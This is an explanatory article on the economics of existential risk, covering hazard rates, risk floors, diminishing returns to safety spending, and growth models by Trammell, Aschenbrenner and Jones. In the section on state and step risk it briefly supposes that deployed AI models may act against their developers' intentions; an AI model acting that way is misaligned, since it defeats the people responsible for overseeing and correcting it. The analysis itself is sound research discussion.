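# Risk floors and diminishing returns in spending to prevent existential catastrophe

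## Hazard rates, survival and what a risk floor is

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Possible causes include asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI systems that their makers cannot control. Governments, companies and charities can spend money to make such events less likely, but how much less likely is disputed. Enough spending might bring the yearly chance of catastrophe as close to zero as anyone likes, or some risk might remain however much people spent. This remaining risk is a risk floor.

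A remaining risk of one in a hundred thousand a year poses almost no danger to anyone alive today, but if it never shrinks, the catastrophe will eventually happen. Economists who weigh growth against survival therefore reach very different conclusions depending on whether their models include a risk floor.

### From yearly risk to long-run survival

The hazard rate, δ, is the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. If there were a thousand copies of human history and 0.1% of the surviving copies ended each year, about one would end in the first year. Once 500 copies remained, about one would end every two years. The number of endings per year would have halved, but each surviving copy would still face a 0.1% risk each year.

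The chance of survival follows from this in two steps. Let S(t) be the probability that humanity is still there at time t. Over a short interval dt, a fraction δ·dt of the surviving histories ends, so S falls at the rate δ·S. Starting from S = 1 today, the solution is

S(t) = e^(−H(t)),

where H(t) is the hazard rate added up from now until t. H is the cumulative risk. It can exceed 1, because it is a sum of hazards and not itself a probability.

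Separate sources of risk combine by adding their hazards, not their probabilities. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on pauses in AI development, has a baseline scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Half of that hazard comes from keeping dangerous systems running and half from building stronger ones. Either half alone would give a 50% chance of catastrophe, but together they give 75%, because the second source can cause a catastrophe only in the half of cases where the first has not.

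Humanity has a positive chance of surviving forever if and only if cumulative risk, H, levels off at a finite total (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024, *Existential Risk and Growth*). S then levels off above zero. If H instead grows without limit, S falls to zero and catastrophe is certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a hazard rate of roughly 0.1% a year for the present day. If the rate stayed constant at 0.1%, H would be 1 after 1,000 years, so the chance of having survived would be e^(−1), or 37%. After 5,000 years it would be under 1%. The average lifetime would be one divided by the hazard rate, or 1,000 years, and half of all histories would end before year 700. The same arithmetic works for a single person. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates that someone who kept the death rate of healthy young adults in rich countries, about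 0.07% a year, for life would live about 1,400 years on average. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an informal paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, points out that the expected time remaining never changes under a constant hazard, so a civilisation that has already lasted 10,000 years at 0.1% can expect another 1,000.

Now suppose the annual hazard starts at 0.1% and falls in inverse proportion to time, so that it is 0.05% after 1,000 years and 0.01% after 9,000. Although the hazard approaches zero, so does the chance of surviving, which is 50% at 1,000 years, 10% at 9,000 and 1% at 99,000. This happens because the hazards added up over time grow without limit. The average lifetime is infinite, because a few histories last long enough to pull the average up, but every history eventually ends. In a borderline version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model, the best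 available policy produces a hazard that falls in this way.

If the hazard instead falls faster, with the inverse square of time, from the same 0.1% start and on the same 1,000-year scale, it adds up to exactly 1 over all time, and humanity has a 37% chance of lasting for ever. In general, a hazard proportional to 1/t^κ has a finite sum only when κ is greater than 1. An exponentially falling hazard also has a finite sum. One that starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 1% a year adds up to 0.1 over all time, which leaves a 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

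If the hazard falls as in the last curve, but towards a floor of one in 100,000 a year instead of zero, the two curves are hard to tell apart for the first few centuries. But H now rises by at least one in 100,000 every year, so it grows without limit. The chance of permanent survival drops from 90% to zero, the average lifetime becomes about 90,000 years, and the chance of reaching a million years is about 1 in 24,000. Any permanent positive floor reduces the chance of permanent survival to zero, and a smaller floor only makes catastrophe likely to come later.

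### Diminishing returns, floors and choices

A risk floor is a positive level that the hazard rate cannot fall below, however much is spent. Plenty of risk can remain after heavy spending even without a floor, and discussions of the subject often confuse risk floors, diminishing returns and optimal residual risk. Diminishing returns mean that each further unit of safety spending removes less risk than the one before. Optimal residual risk is risk that spending could remove, but that a planner leaves in place because removing it costs more than the planner thinks it is worth.

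The four simple curves in the table help to distinguish these. Each starts from a hazard of 100 in 100,000 a year (0.1%), and z is the amount spent, in arbitrary units. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

| Curve | Hazard after spending z (per 100,000 a year) | z = 1 | z = 10 | z = 100 | Does enough money bring risk to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 100 / (1 + z) | 50 | 9 | 1 | As near as anyone likes, never exactly |
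| Exponential to zero | 100 × 2^(−z) | 50 | 0.1 | practically 0 | As near as anyone likes, and much more cheaply |
| Exponential to a floor | 50 + 50 × 2^(−z) | 75 | 50 | 50 | No, it stops at 50 |
| Logarithmic | 100 − 10 × log₂(1 + z) | 90 | 65 | 33 | Yes, at 1,023 units |

All four curves have diminishing returns, but only one has a floor. On the logarithmic curve, every doubling of 1 + z lowers the risk by the same ten points. Progress at the start is slower than on any other curve in the table, yet ten doublings bring the risk to zero. The last stretch should not be taken literally, since the formula gives a negative risk beyond 1,023 units. Early returns therefore reveal very little about where a curve ends. The first unit of spending lowers the floored curve by 25 points and the logarithmic one by 10, so someone who saw only that unit would probably expect the wrong curve to end lower.

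The power law and the exponential both approach zero, but the power law does so much more slowly. On the power law, cutting the hazard to a tenth takes 9 units, and cutting it to a hundredth takes 99. On the exponential, each tenfold cut takes 3.3 units. Researchers have used both shapes. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* describes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model, in which the hazard rises as a power of total consumption and falls as a power of total safety output. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, each year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of AI capability by about 0.36, which is the exponential pattern.

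The cost of reducing the hazard matters because survival depends on how the hazard changes over time. If safety spending rises by the same amount every year, the hazard on the exponential curve falls exponentially over time, and permanent survival is possible. On the power law in the table, the hazard falls like 1/t and catastrophe is certain, so steep diminishing returns can rule out permanent survival even without a floor. Aschenbrenner warned that if risk grows strongly with the scale of the economy while returns to safety research diminish fast, it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe.

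The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the curve with a floor:

δ(z) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−az).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no safety spending, a measures how effective the spending is, and φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove. If φ is 1, the risk falls exponentially toward zero as spending rises. Any smaller φ leaves a floor of (1 − φ)·δ₀. Jones's baseline sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at 0.5, which gives a floor of 0.5%. He also tries values of φ from 0 to 1.

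In his baseline, the risk that remains after optimal spending is higher than the floor. A planner who cares only about people now alive, and who weighs their lives against lost consumption, spends 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. By the formula, that removes about two-thirds of the removable half of the risk, which falls from 1% to about 0.67%. Of the remaining risk, 0.5 percentage points are the floor and 0.17 points are left because the planner chose not to spend more. An observer who saw only the 0.67% could not tell how much of it was the floor.

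This confusion can cause errors much larger than 0.17 points. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, more spending can always lower the hazard. But if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people grow richer (the curvature of utility, γ, is below 1), the hazard settles at a constant positive level under the policy the planner considers best. To people living under that policy, this would look just like a floor, and catastrophe would be just as inevitable in the long run. A planner who cared more about the future would choose a lower hazard, but caring more would not lower a true floor.

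### Where a floor could come from

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction between state risk and step risk to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk builds up for as long as a situation lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. Step risk, which some authors call transition risk, comes once with each new development, and its size does not generally depend on how long the change takes.

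Bostrom's recent paper compares launching a superintelligent AI to heart surgery. An untreated patient runs a small risk each day, which adds up over time. The operation carries a larger risk all at once but, if it goes well, lowers the daily risk. On a chart of survival over time, the daily risk is a state risk, which sets the slope of the line, and the operation is a step risk, which appears as a sudden drop. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* explains that lowering a state risk early helps in every later year, while the date of a step doesn't affect the chance of surviving to a given later time, provided the step is equally dangerous whenever it comes and doesn't change the hazard afterwards.

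*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) sorts dangers into natural state risks, man-made state risks and man-made step risks, and any of these could have a floor.

The oldest risk floor comes from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, which threatened humanity before it had any technology. McAleese cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that these natural risks add up to about 1 in 10,000 per century, which implies an average wait of a million years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural risk out of their hazard rate, so "survival" in their results means avoiding every man-made catastrophe until a natural one happens in the very distant future.

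A floor could also come from technologies that already exist, because halting progress would not remove their danger. Nuclear weapons, for example, are dangerous for as long as people have them or know how to build them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate may well have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the century were replayed enough times, one of them would presumably go wrong. In the 2025 revision of their paper, they object that much of the economic literature treats a world without growth as perfectly safe.

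New technologies would create a risk floor in a different way. Bostrom has likened invention to drawing balls from an urn in which a few of the balls destroy whoever draws them. If every draw carries a 1% risk that no precaution can remove, the chance of surviving a hundred draws is 37%, and a civilisation that keeps drawing forever is certain to be destroyed eventually. This floor exists only while the drawing continues. If all risk comes from the draws themselves (step risk), stopping is the safest course. Slowing down may not reduce the total risk, since it spreads the same draws over more years.

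So the risk that remains matters far more if it recurs every year than if it arises once. McAleese suggests counting the problem of controlling superintelligent AI as solved once the risk from creating it is about 1 in 1,000. If humanity creates such a system only once, it faces that risk only once. A hazard of 1 in 1,000 every year, by contrast, leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years. Jones's 0.5% is also the remaining risk from a single event, at the end of a decade or so, and it would make eventual catastrophe certain only if it kept recurring.

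The EA Forum entry argues that most of the danger lies in moving to new states, because natural risks are mostly state risks and the much larger man-made risks are mostly step risks. That seems too quick, since McAleese counts nuclear war as a state risk and AI may be both kinds at once. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats AI as both. Training a stronger model is dangerous however fast it happens, and every month a model is in use, it may be misused or act against its developers' intentions. Slower capability research therefore leaves the step risk unchanged and adds state risk. A complete pause in capability research stops the step risk, while the state risk from existing models continues but falls as safety knowledge builds up. Gan describes these as conditional scenarios built on judgments about risk, and nobody has measured how the danger divides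 between step and state risk.

People disagree about the hazard that would remain after spending had reduced it as far as possible. It may keep shrinking fast enough for its sum over all future years to stay finite, or it may stop at some positive level, in which case a great deal depends on how long it stays there. A floor of one in 100,000 a year means about a 10% chance of existential catastrophe if it lasts 10,000 years, and eventual catastrophe is certain if it lasts for ever. Some economists think that growing wealth, if spent on safety, can reduce the hazard to zero. Others expect a permanent floor and conclude that safety work today is worth much less than its supporters claim. A third group thinks the answer hardly affects how much to spend now, because saving the people already alive justifies so much spending. A fourth argues that uncertainty about whether the floor exists is a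 reason to put weight on a very long future.

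## The case that growth and safety spending can drive risk towards zero

People tend to give up more for safety as they grow richer. If that continues, a rich enough world might spend so much on safety that the hazard rate falls towards zero, giving humanity a real chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled this idea in a 2019 draft and a 2020 working paper on economic growth. In 2024 he and the economist Philip Trammell, who had supervised that work, replaced the model with a simpler one, and they revised their paper in December 2025. Both models assume there is no risk floor, since more spending on safety always lowers the hazard. The papers examine whether people would ever choose to spend enough.

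### Aschenbrenner's first model

In the first model, everyone works either on consumption or on safety, and either makes goods or invents better ones. Safety goods include pollution controls, treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, and laboratory protection. The hazard rate depends on the total output of each sector:

δ = k·C^ε / Q^η

C is consumption, Q is safety output and k is a constant, while ε and η set how strongly the hazard responds to each sector. Aschenbrenner uses totals instead of amounts per person because the danger of a nuclear winter, for example, depends on the number of warheads, not the number per person. The size of the economy therefore affects the hazard. Doubling both sectors multiplies the hazard by 2^(ε − η), which is a 41% rise if ε is 1.5 and η is 1.

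He compares an economy that keeps a fixed share of its people in safety work with one whose planner moves people into safety work whenever the lower risk is worth the lost consumption.

| Effect of consumption (ε) against safety (η) | Fixed share of people in safety work | Planner who adjusts the share |
|---|---|---|
| ε below η | Hazard falls exponentially, survival possible | Hazard falls exponentially, survival possible |
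| ε equal to η | Hazard stays constant, catastrophe certain | Survival possible if γ is above 1 |
| ε somewhat above η | Hazard grows without limit | Hazard rises, then falls; survival possible if γ is large enough |
| ε far above η | Hazard grows without limit | Catastrophe certain |

Aschenbrenner thinks the evidence makes the first row unlikely and leaves the last two plausible. In the third row, the planner eventually moves almost everyone into safety work, but consumption per person keeps growing because better technology more than makes up for the shrinking share of workers who produce consumption goods.

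Aschenbrenner presented the draft in a 2019 forum thread, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He said there that people deciding whether to speed up growth should focus on the third row, because nothing they do can prevent catastrophe in the fourth. One reader objected that humanity might still last tens of millions of years in the fourth row, and that making such a future longer would be very valuable. Aschenbrenner agreed that this case needed more thought.

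### The planner's problem

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model does without the two sectors. Technology, A, is the highest level of consumption that the economy could provide, and it grows at a constant rate g. A planner chooses x, the share of that potential which people actually consume, so that C = A·x. The rest goes on safety, either through bans on dangerous production methods or through spending on such things as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

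δ = k·A^α·x^β.

A 1% rise in technology raises the hazard by about α%, and a 1% cut in x lowers it by about β%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use α = 1 and β = 2 as an example, so doubling technology doubles the hazard and halving x cuts it to a quarter. They require β to be above 1, so cuts in x have diminishing returns. With β = 2, cutting x from 100% to 90% removes 19% of the original hazard, while cutting it from 20% to 10% removes only 3%, though the hazard still approaches zero as x does.

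They also require β to be larger than α. Replacing x with C/A in the formula shows why:

δ = k·C^β·A^(α − β).

Suppose people keep their consumption, C, fixed and put all the gains from new technology, A, into safety. The hazard then falls only if β is larger than α. With α = 1 and β = 2, each doubling of technology halves the hazard. If β were equal to α, the hazard would stay constant, and if β were smaller, it would rise. In either case, people could keep reducing the hazard only by cutting consumption towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count that as another way of destroying civilisation, so catastrophe in the broad sense would be unavoidable at any speed of growth. They assume that β is larger than α and do not estimate either number, so this condition for survival remains untested.

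The planner wants the highest total of discounted utility over time and counts only the years in which humanity survives. The discount rate, ρ, is 2% a year in the illustration. At that rate a benefit 100 years away counts for about 14% of the same benefit today, so this planner cares little about distant generations. The utility of consumption is

u(C) = (C^(1 − γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

or the logarithm of C when γ is 1. Being dead has a utility of zero, and so does living with a consumption of 1. The curvature, γ, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ at 1.5, utility is 1 at a consumption of 4, 1.8 at 100, and never more than 2. With γ at 0.5, it is 2 at a consumption of 4, 18 at 100, and grows without limit.

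### Why risk rises, peaks and then falls

Suppose the planner considers giving up 1% of consumption. The loss is 1% of C^(1 − γ), which is consumption multiplied by the value of one more unit of it. The sacrifice lowers the hazard δ by β%, which is worth 1% of β·δ·V, where V is the expected value of the future. The planner therefore gives up consumption only once β·δ·V exceeds C^(1 − γ).

In a poor world with little dangerous technology, both δ and V are small and extra consumption is worth a lot. The planner leaves x at 1 and adopts every technology as it arrives, so the hazard grows at the rate αg. As the world grows richer, the hazard and the value of the future rise while the value of extra consumption falls. Eventually the safety gained from a small cut in x is worth as much as the consumption lost. From then on the planner cuts x to keep the two equal, and if γ is above 1 the hazard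 falls. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that Nancy Stokey's 1998 model of pollution works in much the same way.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model from 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so year 75 is 2024. Growth of 2% a year, a discount rate of 2% and γ = 1.5 are central estimates from macroeconomics. Initial technology is 2, which makes a year of life in 2024 worth four times average consumption. With k = 0.00012, the hazard in 2024 is about 0.1% a year, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 work. Technology in 2024 is about 9, so C^(1 − γ) is 0.33. V can never exceed 100 with these parameters, and even then β·δ·V would be 0.22. Because this is less than 0.33, the planner still sacrifices nothing in 2024.

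The table follows the path further, using the model's equations with the same parameters.

| Year | Share of potential consumption kept (x) | Hazard per year | Consumption, relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (2024) | 100% | 0.11% | 1 |
| 100 (2049) | 100% | 0.18% | 1.6 |
| 200 (2149) | 29% | 0.11% | 3.5 |
| 400 (2349) | 2.5% | 0.045% | 17 |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the chance of long-run survival from 2024 onwards at about 65%, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43. Only about 0.035 of this comes in the 25 years before the hazard peaks. Nearly all the rest comes afterwards, because in the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years.

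Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose k, α and β partly so that the hazard would start to fall around year 100 and the chart would be easy to read, so the peak date is not a forecast. They admit that the path looks odd because people sacrifice nothing for safety until the hazard peaks. Real governments already pay for some safety. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true sacrifice was far larger, because that figure leaves out the consumption that regulation prevents. A small change to the hazard formula near x = 1 would let x fall while the hazard is still rising, without affecting the long run.

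### Why survival depends on γ

After the peak, the planner keeps C^(1 − γ) equal to β·δ·V. Rearranging this gives the hazard:

δ = C^(1 − γ) / (β·V).

If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so V, the denominator, eventually levels off. The numerator, C^(1 − γ), shrinks as consumption grows, so the hazard falls exponentially and permanent survival is possible. This holds for any positive discount rate. Even an impatient planner eventually makes the world safe enough, because more consumption becomes worth so little to them that spending on safety is worth more.

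At γ = 1, C^(1 − γ) is always 1, while V grows linearly because utility is the logarithm of exponentially growing consumption. The hazard then falls in proportion to 1/t, too slowly for permanent survival.

If γ is below 1, extra consumption keeps so much of its value that C^(1 − γ) grows. V grows at the same rate, so the hazard settles at a constant:

δ* = (ρ − ρ₀)(1 − γ) / (β + γ − 1), where ρ₀ = (β − α)(1 − γ)g / β.

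With γ at 0.5 and the simulation's other parameters unchanged, ρ₀ is 0.5% and the hazard δ* is 0.5% a year, so a civilisation lasts 200 years on average. The planner still gives up a growing share of potential consumption (x falls by about 1% a year), but this only offsets the extra danger from new technology.

This constant hazard is the risk that remains when the planner spends optimally, not a floor. A more patient planner, with a discount rate of 1%, would settle at about 0.17% a year instead of 0.5%. Permanent survival would require the planner to keep cutting x faster than is optimal under this trade-off.

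Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite studies by economists including Robert Hall and Raj Chetty to support a γ above 1. These studies cover people at existing incomes, but the argument needs γ to stay above 1 at incomes many times higher. If new technologies kept providing things that very rich people badly wanted, extra consumption might keep its value and the hazard might never fall far enough.

### Why stopping growth is fatal when existing technology is dangerous

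In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety." The hazard in the model is a state risk, because it depends on the technology that exists. If technology stops at today's level, the planner never has a reason to change x, so the hazard stays at the same positive level for ever. Catastrophe is then eventually certain, whereas continued growth would give a 65% chance of avoiding it.

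Slow growth can be fatal too. If technology grows in proportion to t^p instead of exponentially, permanent survival requires

p > (β + γ − 1) / ((β − α)(γ − 1)),

which is 5 with the simulation's parameters. An economy whose technology grew like t^4 would improve it 10,000-fold for every tenfold increase in time, and catastrophe would still be certain.

Faster growth reduces total risk because the world has to pass through every level of technology once, and cumulative risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up across levels. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that a sudden ten-year leap in technology in 2024 would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world would skip the risk of those ten years. A more gradual acceleration has a second benefit once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption. A richer future is worth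 more, so the planner protects it more strictly before the extra wealth arrives.

People living through an acceleration before the peak would see the yearly hazard rise and might conclude that growth was making the world less safe. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term could therefore justify slowing down, while concern for long-run survival would not. The long-run benefit of acceleration depends on the economic gain being permanent. A boom that ends with the economy back on its old path raises total risk if it comes before the peak and lowers it if it comes afterwards.

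Growth can also shorten humanity's expected lifetime when γ is below 1. A world that stopped growing at today's 0.1% annual hazard would last about 1,000 years on average. If it kept growing with γ at 0.5, its hazard would rise towards 0.5% a year, which corresponds to an average of 200 years.

The danger of a pause in growth depends on how much risk comes from technology that already exists. In the 2019 thread, one reader argued that the hazard would drop sharply if growth stopped, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. The reader started from Toby Ord's estimate of about a 19% chance of man-made existential catastrophe over the next century, removed the risks from AI and unforeseen technologies, reduced the risk from engineered pandemics, and was left with between 0.3% and 4%.

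A defender of the model replied that Ord's estimate covers the whole century and mostly reflects dangers expected later in it. He supposed that the present hazard was 1% per century and guessed that most of it came from sources such as existing nuclear weapons and climate instability. Stopping growth might then reduce it only to 0.8%. These numbers are illustrative, but if they are roughly right, they also weaken the case against a pause. At 0.8% per century, humanity would have a 92% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 45% chance of lasting 10,000. A permanent stop would still be fatal eventually, but a 30-year pause would expose humanity to only about a quarter of a percentage point of risk from existing technology.

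A pause need not stop safety work either. Another participant pointed out that if safety research continued while consumption stayed constant, the hazard in Aschenbrenner's first model could fall to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results concern growth that speeds up every technology together. They accept that encouraging vaccines while discouraging research that makes it easier to engineer pathogens could reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all technology.

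### When new inventions cause the danger

Stopping invention looks much better if the danger comes from inventing things, which is called a step risk. To cover this case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the amount of new technology added each year and ζ sets how the hazard changes with the speed of invention. If invention stops, Ȧ is zero and so is the hazard.

If invention continues, the result depends on ζ. Suppose first that x stays fixed. When ζ is 1, as in Jones's model of repeated risky discoveries, each invention carries the same risk at any speed, so faster growth only brings the same total risk forward. When ζ is above 1, inventing several things at once is more dangerous than inventing them one after another, so faster growth raises total risk. When ζ is below 1, faster growth lowers total risk.

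Once the planner starts sacrificing consumption for safety, a brief acceleration in invention lowers total risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values of β and γ. Before then, the threshold is only 1, and in the simulation the sacrifices do not begin until about 2049. So the planner's response does not yet give a reason to think that faster invention is safer.

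The higher threshold also relies on one safety measure covering many inventions at once. In the model, halving the risk from two experiments means halving consumption twice if they are carried out in turn, but only once if they are simultaneous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this fits wastewater monitoring for new diseases, which protects against every laboratory in the area, but it does not fit safety equipment that each laboratory needs for itself. They describe their treatment of step risk as far from thorough.

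The December 2025 revision emphasises this trade-off much more. The 2024 working paper claimed that acceleration makes the world less safe only if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself adds enough risk. According to the 2025 abstract, the growth rate that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high," which allows for growth that is too fast.

The revised paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, explains why. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments, faster growth adds step risk but shortens exposure to state risk, so some finite speed can be the safest. That speed is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

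Suppose that, at today's speed, a given amount of technological progress adds 0.08 to cumulative risk from existing technology and 0.02 from new inventions, and that ζ is 2. Doubling the speed halves the first number and doubles the second, so the total falls from 0.10 to 0.08. At four times today's speed the total is 0.10, and at half today's speed it is 0.17. The safest speed is therefore twice today's, but if the two starting numbers were swapped, it would be half of today's. The revised paper's claim that the safest speed may easily be high thus depends on how risk divides between existing technology and new inventions, which nobody has measured.

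### How much depends on the formula

Ben Snodin, who reviewed the 2020 model with help from Trammell, thinks its main conclusions follow from its hazard formula, which has little evidence behind it. The formula holds ε and η constant, but safety technology may be weak now and powerful later, perhaps because mature AI makes the world much safer. In that case, someone who measured ε and η today would wrongly conclude that catastrophe was inevitable. People could also switch to safer kinds of consumption, which would lower ε. Snodin adds that the actual hazard will depend on which technologies arrive first, how dangerous they are and how stable institutions are, none of which a formula with two exponents can capture.

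The results also depend on how the model treats population. In Trammell's version with a fixed population, catastrophe was no longer inevitable when ε was far above η, provided γ was not too small. Snodin called that result provisional and concluded that the 2020 paper should change a reader's beliefs only slightly. He considered it more robust that richer people have reason to spend more on protecting their future, and that a period of high risk followed by safety can arise without many special assumptions about future technologies.

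The 2024 model meets some of this criticism. It needs no population growth, and an appendix extends the main results beyond the specific power functions. It also makes the hazard depend directly on technology. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad had objected that the 2020 model wrongly made consumption the source of danger. But in the 2024 model the hazard can still fall as close to zero as the planner likes, and adding even a small permanent floor would reduce the 65% chance of survival to zero.

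### Rivalry and failures of policy

Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risk, made a different objection in a comment on Snodin's review. The model has a single planner deciding for the whole world, which Shulman thinks means "assuming away approximately all of the problem." Such a planner would never build nuclear weapons, since there would be nobody to use them against, and after the SARS outbreak it would have prepared for a pandemic like COVID-19. Real countries arm themselves and take risks with new technology because they fear being conquered or left behind, and that fear doesn't go away as they grow richer. He argued that a united world could already have high consumption and very low risk.

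Another participant replied that impatience matters more than national divisions. If the United States cared about all countries equally, it might be willing to pay about ten times as much to reduce existential risk. If it cared only about its own people but gave future generations equal weight, the increase would be many times larger. On this view, the model leaves out much of the problem but does include impatience. Shulman answered that concern for the far future can make rivalry worse, because it raises the value of controlling that future. While the United States was the only nuclear power, some scientists argued for a preventive war, saying that totalitarian rule might otherwise last indefinitely.

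In the model, poor coordination between countries can greatly reduce the chance of survival without preventing the hazard from eventually falling. Suppose ten equal countries each decide alone how much to sacrifice for safety, so that each counts only a tenth of the benefit of its own efforts. With the simulation's parameters, the hazard then peaks at about 0.9% around year 180, and the chance of long-run survival drops from 65% to roughly 10%. The hazard still falls in the end because each country becomes more willing to pay for safety as it grows richer.

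An arms race can do worse and keep the hazard from falling at all. In the simulation, technology pushes the hazard up by 2% a year, so the hazard falls only if x falls by more than 1% a year. The ideal planner cuts x only slightly faster than that in the long run, by about 1.2% a year. If fear of rivals kept each country from cutting x by more than 1% a year, the hazard would never fall, however rich the world became. Shulman's objection is therefore decisive if rivalry lasts for ever, and much less so if countries eventually agree to limit the most dangerous technologies.

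Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result depends on good policy. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to technology. The hazard is A·x, where A is the level of technology and x falls like 1/(1 + t)² as safety measures improve. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is finite. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite, so the faster growth removes any chance of permanent survival. Growth is safer in their main model only because the planner tightens safety policy as technology advances.

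Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that slowing technology in general can reduce long-run risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. Current policy may well be failing in this way. They cite Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, for the view that governments spend far less on preventing catastrophe than even ordinary discounting of the future would justify. They also stress that their paper is not an argument against regulating dangerous technology, since growth makes the world safer in their model largely by bringing severe regulation sooner.

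## The case that a lasting floor makes catastrophe certain and safety less valuable

The growth argument requires the hazard to disappear when a society gives up all consumption to spend everything on safety, a condition that Trammell and Aschenbrenner state in an appendix to their 2024 paper. A risk floor violates that condition. Growing richer can still make the world much safer, but it can no longer make survival permanent, and the value of safety work becomes less clear.

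### A constant floor works like a higher discount rate

Suppose a constant hazard, m, remains every year whatever people spend. The total hazard is then

m + k·A^α·x^β.

Call the second part the removable hazard. Humanity now has to escape both parts. The chance of escaping the floor until year t is e^(−mt), and the chance of escaping the removable hazard is S(t), as before. The planner therefore gives a benefit in year t the weight

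e^(−ρt) · e^(−mt) · S(t) = e^(−(ρ + m)t) · S(t).

So a floor changes the planner's problem only by raising the discount rate from ρ to ρ + m. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave room for this by defining ρ as impatience plus any "natural and unavoidable existential risk". Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change had already discounted the welfare of future generations by only 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity would no longer exist.

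A planner who faces a floor behaves like a slightly more impatient one. The value of the future, V, levels off at 1/((ρ + m)(γ − 1)), so a higher floor makes the future less valuable and gives the planner less reason to protect it. In the long run, the removable hazard is proportional to (ρ + m) raised to the power β/(β + γ − 1), which is 0.8 with the simulation's parameters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not work out any cases with a separate floor, but the effects can be calculated from their equations. A floor of 0.1% a year raises the discount rate from 2% to 2.1% and the long-run removable hazard by about 4%. A floor of 1% a year raises that hazard by about 38%. In both cases the hazard still falls by 0.4% a year in the long run, because its rate of decline does not depend on ρ.

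Therefore, the richer world still brings its own dangers under control, but the total hazard settles at m instead of zero. The table multiplies the 65% chance of surviving the removable hazard, measured from 2024, by the chance of surviving the floor hazard.

| Floor (per year) | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
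| 1 in 870,000 | 65% | 64% | 58% | 21% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 59% | 24% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24% | 0.003% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Researchers have used the history of our own and other species to put an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 on natural extinction risk. In the simulation, the removable hazard peaks in about 2049 and then takes roughly 1,800 years to shrink to that level. If nature sets the only floor, most of the danger would therefore be removable until about the year 3800. With a floor of 1 in 1,000, the floor becomes the larger part of the danger before 2200.

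Growth and safety still have value if catastrophe is certain. With a natural floor of 1 in 870,000, humanity's expected lifetime in the simulation is about 0.65 × 870,000, or 565,000 years. The ten-year leap in technology that raised the chance of permanent survival by 0.7 percentage points would now raise the expected lifetime by about 1%, or some 6,000 years. Growth still helps, but by lengthening humanity's future instead of making a permanent one more likely.

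How much the floor matters depends on the planner's patience. At a discount rate of 2%, a floor of 0.1% a year lowers the highest possible value of the future only from 100 to 95. A planner with no impatience discounts the future only for the floor risk, so the highest possible value is 1/(m(γ − 1)). That is 2,000 for a floor of 0.1% and 1.74 million for a floor of 1 in 870,000, an 870-fold difference in the value of humanity's survival. At a discount rate of 2%, the same two floors give values that differ by only about 5%.

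### Floors that rise with technology

A floor may also rise. People who think existential risk is high today usually blame highly destructive technologies. Future technology will probably be far more powerful, so Thorstad argues in the paper *High risk, low reward* that the same reasoning points towards more risk later, unless humanity learns to manage that risk.

Suppose the part of the hazard that no spending can remove was 1 in 100,000 a year in 2024 and grows in proportion to technology, at 2% a year. It reaches 0.1% a year after 230 years and 1% a year after 345. This floor alone would create a 50% chance of catastrophe within about 360 years. However much the planner cuts x, the cuts affect only the removable hazard.

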